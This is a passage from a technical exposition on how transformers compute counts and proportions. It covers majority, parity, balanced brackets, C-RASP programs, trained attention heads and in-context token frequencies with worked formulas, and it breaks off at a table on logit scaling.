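This is negative for a tie and positive for a majority of one, so a threshold of 0 works at every length and no input falls exactly on it.

When the margin is one in a long input, the output has the right sign but the prediction is very uncertain. Classifiers usually turn an output s into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). For s = 0.001 the probability is only 0.50025. Multiplying the output by 5,000 raises it to 0.993, but to keep it that high for a margin of one, the multiplier has to grow in proportion to the input length N.

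Many inputs also contain filler, tokens that are neither 0s nor 1s. If filler has a value of zero, it dilutes the output without changing its sign. Ten 1s and nine 0s give an output of 1/19 on their own and 1/1,000 among 981 filler tokens. A small error in the filler's value does much more damage. If each filler token has a value of 0.01, the 981 tokens add 9.81 to the sum, almost ten times the margin of 1. A head can avoid both problems by giving filler a low attention score.

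### Parity depends on every symbol

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Changing any single symbol always changes the answer. For majority, a single change can alter the answer only near a tie. About 5% of random binary strings of 1,001 symbols are this close, with counts that differ by one.

Chiang and Cholak start from a lemma by Hahn (2020), which shows that changing one input symbol changes a transformer encoder's output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the input length. A parity classifier must therefore become less confident on all strings as they get longer. The lemma assumes that no step of the network can magnify small differences without limit, and layer normalization in its original form breaks this assumption.

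Chiang and Cholak nevertheless built a two-layer transformer that decides parity at every length. Its first head obtains k/n, where k is the number of 1s, and also 1/n from a start token. Each position i also has a position code that contains i/n. The MLP at position i then combines three ReLU units:

[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)]/n

This equals 1/n at position i = k and 0 at every other position, so the network marks the position whose number equals the count, without computing k itself. A second part of the position code is 1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. Two heads in the second layer use it to test whether the marked position is odd, one by attending more to odd positions and the other by attending more to even ones.

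For even n, the final output has size 2·tanh(c)/n², where c is a positive constant that sets how strongly the two heads are biased toward their positions. At n = 1,000 this is at most 0.000002, about 500 times smaller than the output for a majority of one. The network still classified all test strings of up to 1,000 symbols correctly.

Chiang and Cholak found, as other researchers had, that transformers did not learn parity in training. *The Counting Power of Transformers* cites theoretical and experimental studies finding that transformers learn majority efficiently and parity poorly. The paper also proves that a transformer with average-hard attention and no positional encoding cannot decide parity for all lengths, even with an end marker that occurs exactly once. Such a network can only test polynomial inequalities in the token counts. On a string of a's alone, each polynomial depends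 only on the number of a's and keeps the same sign once that number is large enough. The network's answer therefore stops changing at some length, whereas parity changes with every added a.

### How trained heads decide majority

Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, trained small transformers on a majority task called Count01. An input consists of 0s, 1s and filler 2s in random order, followed by an equals sign. The network must output a 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and a 5 otherwise, then an end-of-sequence token.

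The networks had one attention layer, no MLP and no position embeddings. The 7,000 training inputs contained between 0 and 100 of each symbol. In the 1,500 test inputs, the numbers of 0s and 1s were between 151 and 200, and the number of 2s was between 0 and 200. A network that had learned answers for particular counts would fail on these inputs, while one that compares proportions should pass. The test also includes close cases, since about 2% of such inputs are ties and another 4% have a margin of one.

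Most of the analysis concerns networks with 32 embedding dimensions and 16 heads, or two dimensions per head. These networks almost always reached near-perfect accuracy. To find out what each head contributes, Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the head's output at the equals sign on the training inputs and measured its accuracy on the test inputs. About half of the heads scored above 98%, roughly what a head would get if it were wrong only on ties. About 40% scored close to 50%, and a few fell in between.

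The attention weights explain the difference. In a one-layer network without position embeddings, the ratio between the weights of two tokens is the same for every input, so two ratios describe how a head treats the three symbols. The table shows two successful and two failed heads.

| Weight of a 0 relative to a 1 | Weight of a 0 relative to a 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 98% |
| 1.05 | 29 | 99% |
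| 4,898 | 4,113 | 51% |
| 70 | 0.51 | 53% |

Successful heads gave 0s and 1s nearly equal weight and gave filler less than a tenth as much.

The 0s and 1s don't need exactly equal weights, because the classifier can move its threshold. If a 0 has w times the weight of a 1, then the 1s hold a share of n₁/(n₁ + w·n₀) of the weight on the two symbols, and a tie always gives 1/(1 + w). But an extreme ratio pushes the outputs close together. Near a tie with n of each symbol, one more 1 raises the share by about

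w/((1 + w)²·n)

This is 1/(4n) for w = 1 and about a third of that for w = 10. For w = 4,898 it is about 1,200 times smaller than for w = 1, and the outputs of that head did collapse almost to a single point.

Filler tokens (the 2s) pull a head's output toward their value vector. Unless the classifier's decision line passes through that vector, the number of 2s affects the answer. A two-dimensional head can usually have a line through both this vector and the point where ties fall. But when filler gets most of the weight, the outputs lie so close together that a fitted classifier may not find this line.

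Zsámboki and colleagues tested the role of attention by changing only the attention weights in a trained network. They set the weight on filler (all tokens except 0s and 1s) to zero and varied the ratio between the weights on 0s and 1s. Every head separated the classes almost perfectly when the ratio was between 0.1 and 10, and accuracy dropped sharply outside this range. They also kept the weights on 0s and 1s equal and varied the weight on filler, and accuracy rose as that weight fell. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation between weights and accuracy, because heads that failed with their original weights succeeded with the new ones, so their value vectors must already have been usable.

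This account leaves out the BOS token and the equals sign because each occurs once and so adds only a constant to the weighted sum, before the softmax normalizes it. That constant still shifts the point at which the answer changes, as the value of −1/2 does in the example of ties. A large constant would make a head give the wrong answer on inputs with nearly equal counts.

### Why good heads fail alone

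The successful heads look useless individually when tested through the network's own output layer. When Zsámboki and colleagues set the outputs of all heads but one to zero, 15 of the 16 heads scored 50%. When two heads were kept, only two pairs scored above 80%. A fitted classifier came close to perfect accuracy with three or four heads, while the network's output layer needed all 16.

Most heads contribute a large constant bias along with their evidence. Suppose one head adds between 4.5 and 5.5 to the score for a 4, depending on the input, and another subtracts between 4.5 and 5.5. Alone, the first head always favours a 4 and the second always favours a 5, so each is right about half the time. When their contributions are added, the biases cancel and the evidence determines the answer. Zsámboki and colleagues confirmed that the evidence is there by measuring the area under the ROC curve,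 which depends only on how a head's scores rank the inputs, not on where the threshold lies. Most heads did well on this measure.

The proposed explanation for the biases is that they are a compromise between two tasks. The same output layer has to favour a 4 or a 5 after the equals sign, and the end-of-sequence token after that digit. Within a single head, the scores of these three tokens keep roughly the same order in both places, but the balance shifts toward the end-of-sequence token in the second. This explanation fits the scores, though training the same network without an end-of-sequence token would test it more directly.

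Apart from the biases, the heads seem to do the same job rather than divide it, for example by having one head count 0s and another count 1s. Pairs of heads rarely did much better than the better head alone. Zsámboki and colleagues also averaged the heads' separate accuracies, weighting each head by how strongly the output layer uses it. Across training checkpoints, this average had a correlation of 0.72 with the accuracy of the whole network. This supports the idea that the heads work as an ensemble, but leaves about half of the variation in the network's accuracy unexplained.

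### Comparisons written as logical formulas

Majority is one of a large family of comparisons that uniform averaging can decide. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, describe the family with a logic whose formulas can express that exactly x positions have some property. Majority becomes "exactly x positions hold a 0, exactly y positions hold a 1, and y is greater than x". (The paper's formula reverses the inequality by mistake.) Formulas can add counts and multiply them by constants, but they can't multiply two counts together.

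Every formula in this logic has an equivalent form that first counts the positions with certain simple properties and then compares the counts. A transformer can work in the same order, with lower layers that mark the positions that have each property and a head with equal attention scores that averages the marks. With n symbols and a start token, this gives x/(n + 1) for each count x. The start token supplies 1/(n + 1), and the remaining layers compare these values. Because of the division, the network represents true and false with positive and negative numbers rather than 1 and 0.

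For example, "more 1s than 0s" becomes a test of whether

n₁/(n + 1) − n₀/(n + 1)

is positive. "More than four 1s" becomes a test of whether

n₁/(n + 1) − 4·1/(n + 1)

is positive. The second test uses the number from the start token, because a fixed number such as 4 has to shrink by the same factor as the count. A linear comparison therefore needs a reference token only when it involves a constant other than zero.

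Chiang and colleagues prove that transformers can recognize every set of strings that a formula of this logic defines. Conversely, they prove that transformers storing numbers with a fixed number of digits recognize only sets that the logic can define. The two results don't match exactly, because the first allows unlimited precision. Neither covers causal masks. The logic also can't express which of two positions comes first, only regular patterns such as whether a position is odd or even.

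### Comparing running counts

With a causal mask, uniform attention can count the positions up to and including the current one that have a given property, so the counts depend on the order of the symbols. *Counting Like Transformers* makes this running count the basic operation of C-RASP, a restricted version of RASP whose programs can add, subtract and compare such counts. At position i, a causal head averages over i symbols and the BOS token, so the network stores a running count C(i) as C(i)/(i + 1).

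To turn a stored difference into a yes or no, the MLP computes a threshold function. Let X be the difference between two running counts, for example the number of 1s minus the number of 0s so far. The function is

T(X) = min(0.5/(i + 1), (X − 0.5)/(i + 1)) − min(0, X/(i + 1))

ReLU units can compute both minima, since min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y). The table leaves out the common factor 1/(i + 1).

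| X | min(0.5, X − 0.5) | min(0, X) | T(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The function returns 0.5/(i + 1) for every lead of one or more and −0.5/(i + 1) for every tie or deficit. It uses the value 1/(i + 1), which the BOS token supplies, but never divides by it. To test whether one count is at most another, the paper adds 0.5 to the difference before applying the function. This fails when the counts are equal, because T(0.5) is 0. Adding 1 instead fixes the test.

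The MLP applies the function to every entry of the vector, so all entries end up with the same absolute value. Layer normalization then rescales them to 1 or −1, whatever the length. This step overwrites the stored counts, so the network must finish using them first. It also assumes exact layer normalization, but implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.00001, a common setting, an entry of 0.0005 at i = 999 becomes about 0.16 instead of 1. The sign is still right, but the network has lost most of the amplification.

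Each comparison gives a truth value at every position, and the next layer can count those values. For example, to check that no a comes after a b, the program counts the b's so far and marks each a where that count is at least 1. It then counts the marks and accepts if there are none. The standard test for balanced brackets works the same way. The network needs at most as many layers as the depth to which such counts are nested.

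### Comparing products of counts

C-RASP can compare only sums and differences of counts. *The Counting Power of Transformers* shows how repeated averaging can also multiply them. Suppose the input has three a's, eight b's and an end marker, and the task is to decide whether there are fewer b's than the square of the number of a's. The first layer gives every position the shares 3/12 and 8/12. The MLP then keeps the number 3/12 at the positions that hold an a and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. It can do this with the ReLU unit

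max(0, y − (1 − u))

where y is the share and u is 1 at an a and 0 at other tokens. The second layer averages the result and obtains 3·(3/12)/12 = 9/144, which is the square of the count divided by 12².

The network must also put the number of b's over 144 before it can compare the two. It does this by multiplying by the count of the end marker, which is 1. As before, it keeps 8/12 only at the end marker and averages again, which gives 8/144. The difference is 1/144, so the answer is yes. A comparison between products of up to r counts needs at most r attention layers, and the smallest difference shrinks like 1/(N + 1)^r. With average-hard attention and no positions, a single layer can decide only linear comparisons.

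The paper tests whether training finds such solutions on strings of a's and b's in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Encoders without positional encodings were trained on 500,000 strings of up to 500 symbols. The best reached 99% accuracy on new strings of the same lengths and 94% to 97% on strings of 501 to 1,000 symbols. The paper concludes that transformers can efficiently learn comparisons that C-RASP can't express.

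The results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. For k = 5, any string of 501 to 1,000 symbols satisfies the condition exactly when it has at least four a's, because 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁵ is 1,024. A network could therefore classify all of these strings correctly with a linear comparison that C-RASP can express. For k = 2, the number of a's needed rises from 22 at 501 symbols to 32 at 1,000, so a fixed cutoff in the middle of that range would misclassify only strings whose number of a's falls within it. Accuracy on strings near the boundary would be a better test of whether a network computes a power.

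### What training finds

Count01 makes it possible to measure how often training finds a solution that is known to exist. Zsámboki and colleagues built a network by hand that solves the whole task with one head and one-dimensional embeddings. In their construction a 1 gets e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of a 0, and the head's output at the equals sign is approximately

K + e·n₁/(n₀ + e·n₁)

where K is a large constant. A tie gives K + 0.731. Three 1s and two 0s give K + 0.803, and two 1s and three 0s give K + 0.644, so a single threshold separates the answers. The approximation holds if the input has at least one 0 or 1 and far fewer than e^K filler tokens.

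They then trained 650 one-head networks of this size and fitted a linear classifier to each head. None classified every test input correctly, and only 0.6% reached 98% accuracy. When the embedding had 32 dimensions and the head still had one, 74 of 100 networks reached 98% and 17 were perfect. The extra dimensions aren't needed to solve the task, but they make training far more likely to succeed. Extra heads did not have this effect. With two embedding dimensions, 1.7% of heads trained alone were perfect, compared with 0.2% of heads trained in groups of 64.

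Success at one length also doesn't guarantee success at much greater lengths. Chiang and Cholak studied the task of deciding whether the first symbol of a string is a 1. If a head gives the first position a fixed score advantage, that position's attention weight shrinks toward zero as the string grows. Trained networks had difficulty generalizing from short strings to long ones. Multiplying all attention scores by log n, where n is the string's length, improved generalization because the advantage then grows with the string. With this scaling, an original advantage of 1 keeps the weight at about one half, and a larger one makes it approach 1. The same change improved machine translation of sentences longer than those in training. A majority head that relies on a fixed score gap to suppress filler faces a similar problem. Count01 tests this only mildly, because its longest test inputs have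 at most twice as much filler as its training inputs.

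## Recognizing balanced brackets from running proportions

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a closing partner after it and every closing bracket has an opening partner before it. A transformer can check this much as it decides majority, by the sign of the difference between the proportions of opening and closing brackets, but it must check the sign at every position, not only at the end. Researchers often train networks on brackets because brackets nest, as blocks of program code do, and because the correct answer is always known.

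Dyck-1 is the set of balanced strings with one kind of bracket, such as "(())()". Dyck-k has k kinds of bracket, and each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. Shuffle-Dyck also has several kinds, but it only requires each kind to balance separately. For example, "([)]" is in Shuffle-Dyck, since its round brackets form "()" and its square brackets form "[]", but it isn't in Dyck-2 because the ")" comes while the "[" is still open.

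### Two checks on a running balance

The balance at a position is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to and including that position. A string belongs to Dyck-1 if its balance never falls below zero and is zero at the end.

A causal head that gives every bracket the same attention score can compute the balance up to a division. If an opening bracket has the value 1 and a closing bracket the value −1, the output at position i is

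(opens − closes)/i

As with majority, only the sign matters, so the head needs no BOS token. For "())(" the outputs are as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Balance | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

The string "())(" ends with a running value of zero, like the balanced string "()()", but it is unbalanced because its running value is −1/3 at position 3. A head in a second layer has to carry this information to the final position. If the first MLP writes a 1 wherever the running value is negative and a 0 elsewhere, a second-layer head that averages these marks outputs 1/4 for "())(" and 0 for every string whose running value never drops below zero.

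The MLP's conversion to 0 and 1 reduces the precision needed to detect a failure. If the balance of a string of 1,000 brackets is negative only once, near the end, the average of the marks is 0.001. Without the conversion, the second head would average a single value of −0.001 with 999 others, and the failure would change its output by only 0.000001.

In the construction for Shuffle-Dyck from *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, each kind of bracket has two entries in the embedding, one for the balance and one for its negative. A single head with equal scores averages all the entries at once. The ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero, so the second entry is positive only where closing brackets of that kind outnumber opening ones. A string is valid if these second entries are zero everywhere and all entries are zero at the last position. The construction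 leaves this final test to an additional layer.

### The running balance in RASP

Weiss and colleagues restate the construction as a short RASP program for two kinds of bracket. For each kind, the program computes the fractions of opening and closing brackets among the tokens so far and subtracts the second from the first. For "([)]", the differences are 1, 1/2, 0, 0 for round brackets and 0, 1/2, 1/3, 0 for square ones. One `aggregate` then checks whether any difference is negative, and another checks whether both are zero at the last position. "([)]" passes both tests. The program compiles to two layers and three heads, because one head in the first layer computes all the fractions.

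Their program for Dyck-1 has a slightly different task, which is to label every prefix of the string as balanced (T), incomplete but still possible to balance (P), or beyond repair (F). The labels for "())(" are P, T, F, F, since no later bracket can match the second ")". The program needs two layers of one head each. The first computes the balance, and the second checks for a negative balance at the current position or before it. The program also multiplies the fractions by the position to get whole numbers, although the signs alone would be enough.

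### Matching brackets by depth

Recognizing Dyck-2 requires the same two checks on the total balance of all brackets, and also requires comparing each closing bracket with its partner. The partner may be far away, and the brackets between them can be of any kind. Weiss and colleagues' program finds the partner in two steps. It first assigns each bracket a depth, which is the balance after an opening bracket or before a closing one, so that partners have the same depth. It then uses `selector_width` to number the brackets at each depth from left to right. The partner of a closing bracket is the bracket at the same depth whose number is one lower.

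| Bracket in "([)]" | ( | [ | ) | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Number at that depth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Partner | | | [ | ( |

The ")" has a "[" as its partner, so the program outputs F from that position on.

The sign of the running proportion is not enough to match brackets, because the network has to test whether the depths at two positions are equal. In "([])" the outer brackets both have depth 1, but a uniform head divides the depth by the position, which gives 1 at the first bracket and 1/4 at the last. To compare the depths, the network has to undo this division, which requires the position or a reference token whose attention weight reveals it.

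The program uses four layers, which compute the depths, number the brackets, fetch the partners and look for earlier mistakes. Weiss and colleagues also describe a three-layer version that skips the numbering and picks the latest opening bracket at the same depth. This requires `select_best`, an operation that RASP lacks, which keeps only the highest-scoring position in each row of a selector. A softmax head can approximate it by giving later positions higher scores. Weiss and colleagues note that Hahn (2020) proved Dyck-2 impossible for transformers with hard attention, where each head attends to only one position. This limit doesn't apply to their program because its heads average over positions.

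Two layers are enough if the network only has to predict which brackets may follow a valid prefix. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves this for any number of kinds of bracket. The first layer computes the balance divided by the position with a uniform causal head, and the MLP turns this into a depth. The second layer attends to a bracket at the right depth. It encodes depths as angles, so the dot product is highest when two depths match, and smaller terms in the score favour later positions and opening brackets. If the encoding has to cover depths up to 100, the dot products for neighbouring depths differ by only 0.00005 to 0.0002, so the scores need a very large multiplier to separate them.

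### Training small networks on brackets

For the labelling task, Weiss and colleagues trained the same kind of networks as for histograms, using strings of brackets and a neutral filler token. The best two-layer network for Dyck-1 labelled 99.67% of tokens correctly, and the best three-layer network for Dyck-2 labelled 99.85%. The table shows averages over the four networks of each size.

| Task | Size from RASP | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
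|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 (2 layers, 1 head) | 99.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Dyck-2 (3 layers, 1 head) | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.1% |

The losses are small compared with those for double histograms, and they are weak evidence that the tasks need the extra layer. A one-layer Dyck-1 network that uses only the sign of the current balance makes mistakes only after the balance has been negative and recovered, as at the last bracket of "())(", and such positions may be rare. For Dyck-2, the smaller network did worse with two heads and a larger embedding than with one head and a smaller embedding, so some of the loss probably comes from training rather than a lack of capacity. The networks' attention patterns didn't match the programs in either task.

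*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* found a much closer match between theory and training on a simpler task. Its networks read only valid strings and predicted which symbols could come next. One layer suffices for this task because a valid string never has a negative balance, and a closing bracket of a given kind is allowed exactly when the balance of that kind is positive. The networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, and a string counted as correct only if the network predicted every step correctly.

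| Position information (Shuffle-Dyck, two kinds) | Length 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask only | 100% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Absolute encodings | 100% | 85.2% | 63.3% |
| Relative encodings | 100% | 51.6% | 3.8% |

The paper then inspected the smallest network that generalized well. Its attention was uniform, its value vectors for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes, and the entries of the head's output had a correlation of about 0.99 with the balance divided by the position. All three results match the construction, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a trained network that computes running proportions. However, the network is small, and the evidence is correlational because the paper didn't test whether changing the running proportion changes the predictions.

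Two variants show where a single uniform average stops working. In Reset-Dyck-1, a reset symbol cancels everything before it. In one layer with only a causal mask, the weight and value of this symbol can't depend on what came before it. Moving it from the start of a string to the middle therefore doesn't change the output at the last position, although it may change the correct answer. One-layer networks reached 45.1% at the training lengths, and two-layer networks reached 100%.

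The other variant limits the depth of nesting. After a run of opening brackets, the running proportion is 1 however long the run is, so a network without positions or a BOS token can't detect when the depth reaches the limit. Position encodings remove this obstacle in principle, but networks with them reached only 74.6% for a limit of two at the training lengths, and 3.1% on longer strings.

### Stack-like attention and the start token

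A conventional program checks Dyck-k by adding each opening bracket to a list, called a stack, and removing the latest one when a closing bracket arrives. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, tested whether transformers learn something similar. They trained causal networks with two layers and four heads, some with a start token and some without, to predict the set of possible next brackets on strings of up to 50 symbols. They also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and can keep a counter in memory. The table shows the share of strings with no mistake at any position.

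| Network | Dyck-1, length 102–126 | Dyck-2, length 76–100 | Dyck-2, length 102–126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no start token | 98.88% | 14.52% | about 0% |
| Transformer, start token | 100% | 93.34% | 58.82% |
| LSTM, no start token | 99.64% | 88.30% | 73.20% |

The start token hardly matters for Dyck-1, where the sign of the balance is enough, but makes a large difference for Dyck-2, where the network has to find a particular earlier bracket.

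In the networks with a start token, the second layer behaved much like a stack. After a closing bracket, one head put most of its weight on the latest opening bracket that was still open, or on the start token if none was left. Ebrahimi and colleagues counted an attention map as compatible with a stack if, for every closing bracket, at least one head put its highest weight on the correct earlier bracket. They left out closing brackets that end a balanced stretch, for which the correct target would be the start token. At the training lengths, all maps from networks with a start token were compatible. For Dyck-2, almost none of the maps from networks without a start token were, even at lengths of 40 to 50, where these networks made almost no mistakes. These networks must have solved the short strings with another method, which failed on longer ones.

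These results fit two explanations of what the start token does. It may act as the bottom of the stack, as Ebrahimi and colleagues propose, or it may help the first layer turn running proportions into depths, as a reference token would. The comparison of attention maps can't distinguish between them because it covers only the second layer, where a network that computes depths in the first layer would also attend to the matching bracket.

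### Solving Dyck with uniform attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that two layers with uniform attention, a causal mask and a start token are enough to solve bounded Dyck-k, in which the nesting depth has a limit. The network needs neither position encodings nor stack-like attention.

The running average can encode the whole stack of open brackets. Suppose the first layer labels each bracket with its kind and depth, and the second layer's average has one entry for each combination of the two. An opening bracket adds 1 to its entry and its partner adds −1 to the same entry, so every matched pair cancels. After "([]", the only nonzero entry is the one for a round bracket at depth 1. It equals 1/4 because the average covers four tokens, including the start token. The MLP finds the deepest nonzero entry and predicts ")". This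 works because the MLP only has to distinguish zero entries from positive ones.

The start token is necessary because of the depth limit. Without it, "((" and "((((" would give the same output, but with a limit of four, only "((" can continue with another opening bracket.

Wen and colleagues also characterize the solutions more generally, for two-layer networks whose first layer passes on only the kind and depth of each bracket. Inserting many copies of a matched pair into a prefix should not change the prediction of the next bracket. If a pair leaves any remainder in the second head's output, enough copies will make this remainder dominate, and the information about the last open bracket will be lost after layer normalization. The contributions of a matched pair must therefore cancel exactly if the network is to handle every length. The two brackets don't need equal attention, since an opening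 bracket can receive twice the weight of its partner if its value vector is half as long. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including uniform attention and stack-like attention.

To see which attention patterns training finds, Wen and colleagues trained networks with two layers and one head on Dyck-2 with a depth limit of four and strings shorter than 28 brackets. All networks reached at least 97% accuracy in predicting the closing bracket at the end of a prefix, but most attention maps did not look like a stack, and they changed with the random initialization. Networks with attention weights fixed to be uniform reached more than 99%. Wen and colleagues conclude that we should not expect ordinary training to produce the pattern that Ebrahimi and colleagues found. However, Ebrahimi and colleagues used longer strings with no depth limit, and their four heads gave their criterion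 four chances to find a match at each bracket.

Wen and colleagues also measured the variation between maps, as the sum of squared differences between attention weights on one 16-bracket prefix. Across 40 initializations, the average was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random attention patterns. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because random patterns spread their weight thinly and so differ little from one another in this measure, while two sharply focused maps that disagree about a single bracket differ by 2. The variety of the maps and the success of the uniform networks are better evidence. The average fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer's output to a simple code for kind and depth, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the first layer's output.

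The theory also predicts which networks will handle long strings. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, networks did better the more closely their matched pairs cancelled. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty that applied when placing a balanced string in front of the input changed the network's predictions. With this penalty, the pairs cancelled more closely and accuracy on long strings improved. How closely pairs cancel depends on both the attention weights and the value vectors, so it can't be read from an attention map, which shows only the weights.

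### Inferring an algorithm from attention

An attention map is therefore weak evidence about a network's algorithm. Two networks with uniform attention can keep very different information, such as one balance for each kind of bracket or a full list of the open ones. Networks can also solve the same task with different maps. On the majority task, Zsámboki and colleagues found that heads with quite different attention weights separated the classes equally well, and they see this as support for the findings of Wen and colleagues. A single weight matrix is no better as evidence, because Wen and colleagues prove that two networks that compute different functions can share any one of their weight matrices exactly.

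Stronger evidence comes from changing a network's internal values and observing the effect. Interpretability researchers have done this for a three-layer classifier with two heads per layer and no causal mask, trained on strings of up to 40 round brackets. They concluded that it computes running proportions from right to left. At each opening bracket, one first-layer head spreads its attention over that bracket and everything after it. Opening and closing brackets contribute to the head's output in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.995), so the output is roughly proportional to (opens − closes) divided by the number of brackets in that stretch. Read from the right, a balanced string never has more opening than closing brackets at any point. One later head appears to respond if the running proportion violates this condition at any position, and two others appear to test whether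 the totals are equal and whether the string starts with an opening bracket.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the network's internal values with values from other strings that should be equivalent if the account is right. They then measured the classifier's loss, where lower is better. The intact network had a loss of 0.0003, and one with shuffled answers had a loss of 4.30. Testing only the division of labour among the later heads gave a loss of about 0.30, while testing the detailed account of how those heads get their information gave 1.22. For comparison, predicting a 26% chance of balance for every string, which is the share of balanced strings, would give about 0.57. The broad account therefore holds up fairly well, but the detailed one misses something important. Part of the gap arises because the first-layer head also attends a little to brackets on the wrong side.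 Allowing for this improved the results for the running check.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies similar tests to a much larger network and traces the completion of closing brackets to 26 of its 144 heads and MLPs. Some of these encode the tokens, others update a representation of the stack, and later ones read off the kind of bracket that is needed. The stack representation is a sum with one term for the content of each stack level. It resembles the inventory that uniform attention can produce, although heads with uneven attention could also build such a sum. Removing the representation from the components that write it lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the network uses the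 stack representation to choose the closing bracket. The paper's four subspaces, for tokens, stack, position and answer, preserve about 76% of the network's preference for the right bracket, so some of the computation lies outside them.

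## Token frequencies in the context as predictions

A language model can use the proportions that a uniform head computes to predict the next token. If three of the four tokens so far are a's, a simple guess is that the next token is an a with probability 3/4. A token's share of the current input is its in-context frequency, which can differ greatly from its frequency in the training data. A surname that makes up one in a million training tokens may make up one in fifty tokens of an article about a person with that name, and only the input contains this information.

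A model can also use an induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. The head attends to the token right after an earlier copy of the current token and raises the probability of the token it attends to. In "a a b a", b came after the most recent earlier a, so a head that attends to that b raises the probability of b. The table shows how much the predictions can differ.

| Rule | Probability of a | Probability of b |
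|---|---|---|
| In-context frequency | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Copy what followed the latest earlier a | 0 | 1 |
| Average what followed every earlier a | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### A head that outputs the token distribution

The histogram head of Yehudai and colleagues attends evenly to all tokens and copies their identities, so it already outputs in-context frequencies if every token type has its own dimension. Dividing by N was an obstacle to counting, but it is not a problem here because probabilities must be proportions.

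Trained transformers seem to represent proportions more readily than counts. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) trained several kinds of network to predict strings from formal languages, then trained small MLPs, called probes, to read frequencies from the networks' internal vectors. The probes recovered the frequencies of single tokens with fairly low error in every architecture. For the frequencies of pairs and triples, probes on transformers did much better than probes on other networks, but this advantage disappeared for raw counts. These results don't show whether the networks use the information that the probes recovered.

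### The BOS token as a prior

The estimate 3/4 is based on only four tokens, and the same rule gives probability zero to every token that has not yet occurred. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so it is infinite if that probability is zero. A BOS token can prevent this.

Suppose the BOS token has the relative weight λ, as in a counting head, but its value is a probability distribution p over the possible next tokens. For a token type that occurs c times among the N other tokens and has probability p in the BOS token's value, the head outputs

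(c + λp)/(N + λ)

For "a a b a" with λ = 2 and p = 1/2 for each letter, this gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3 for a and (1 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 1/3 for b. The output is p when the text is empty and approaches the observed frequency as N grows.

This derivation uses only the weighted average. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) prove the case where p is uniform, as part of a larger construction.

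The formula is also a standard result in Bayesian statistics. Suppose the tokens are drawn independently from an unknown distribution with a Dirichlet prior, which has one positive parameter α for each token type. The posterior mean of a type's probability is then its count plus its α, divided by N plus the sum of all the α's. Setting α = λp gives the head's output, so the BOS token acts like λ imaginary tokens that came before the text, distributed according to p.

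If every distribution is equally likely beforehand, each α is 1 and λ equals m, the number of token types. The BOS token's score must then exceed the others by ln m, which is 0.69 for two types and 10.8 for 50,000.

Other priors require more than a weighted average. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence. In one training condition, the coin's bias was equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the best prediction is the formula above with λ = 2. In the other, the bias was either 0.2 or 0.8. After n₁ ones and n₀ zeros, the odds that the bias is 0.8 are then 4^(n₁ − n₀) to 1. Three ones and one zero give odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 0.76 that the next flip is a one. Six ones and two zeros, in the same proportions, give odds of 256 to 1 and a probability of 0.80. A network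 therefore needs the length, or a reference token, as well as the average.

Feder and Urbanke tested both networks on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the network trained on those two biases had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other network's. The difference between the two ideal Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, and both figures had a standard error of 0.015. Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention accumulates the counts and the MLP learns the function that turns them into a prediction. The match in bits is strong evidence that the networks learned the right predictions, but it doesn't test whether attention and the MLP play these roles.

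### The final softmax needs logarithms

The derivation leaves out a model's last step, which turns its output scores, called logits, into probabilities with another softmax. For a token to get probability q, its logit must be ln q plus a constant shared by all tokens. If a head outputs the proportions 2/3 and 1/3 directly as logits, token a gets a probability of 0.58 instead of 0.67.

Multiplying the proportions by a factor s helps, but no single s is right for all of them. The table shows the result for two token types.

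| Correct probability of a | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
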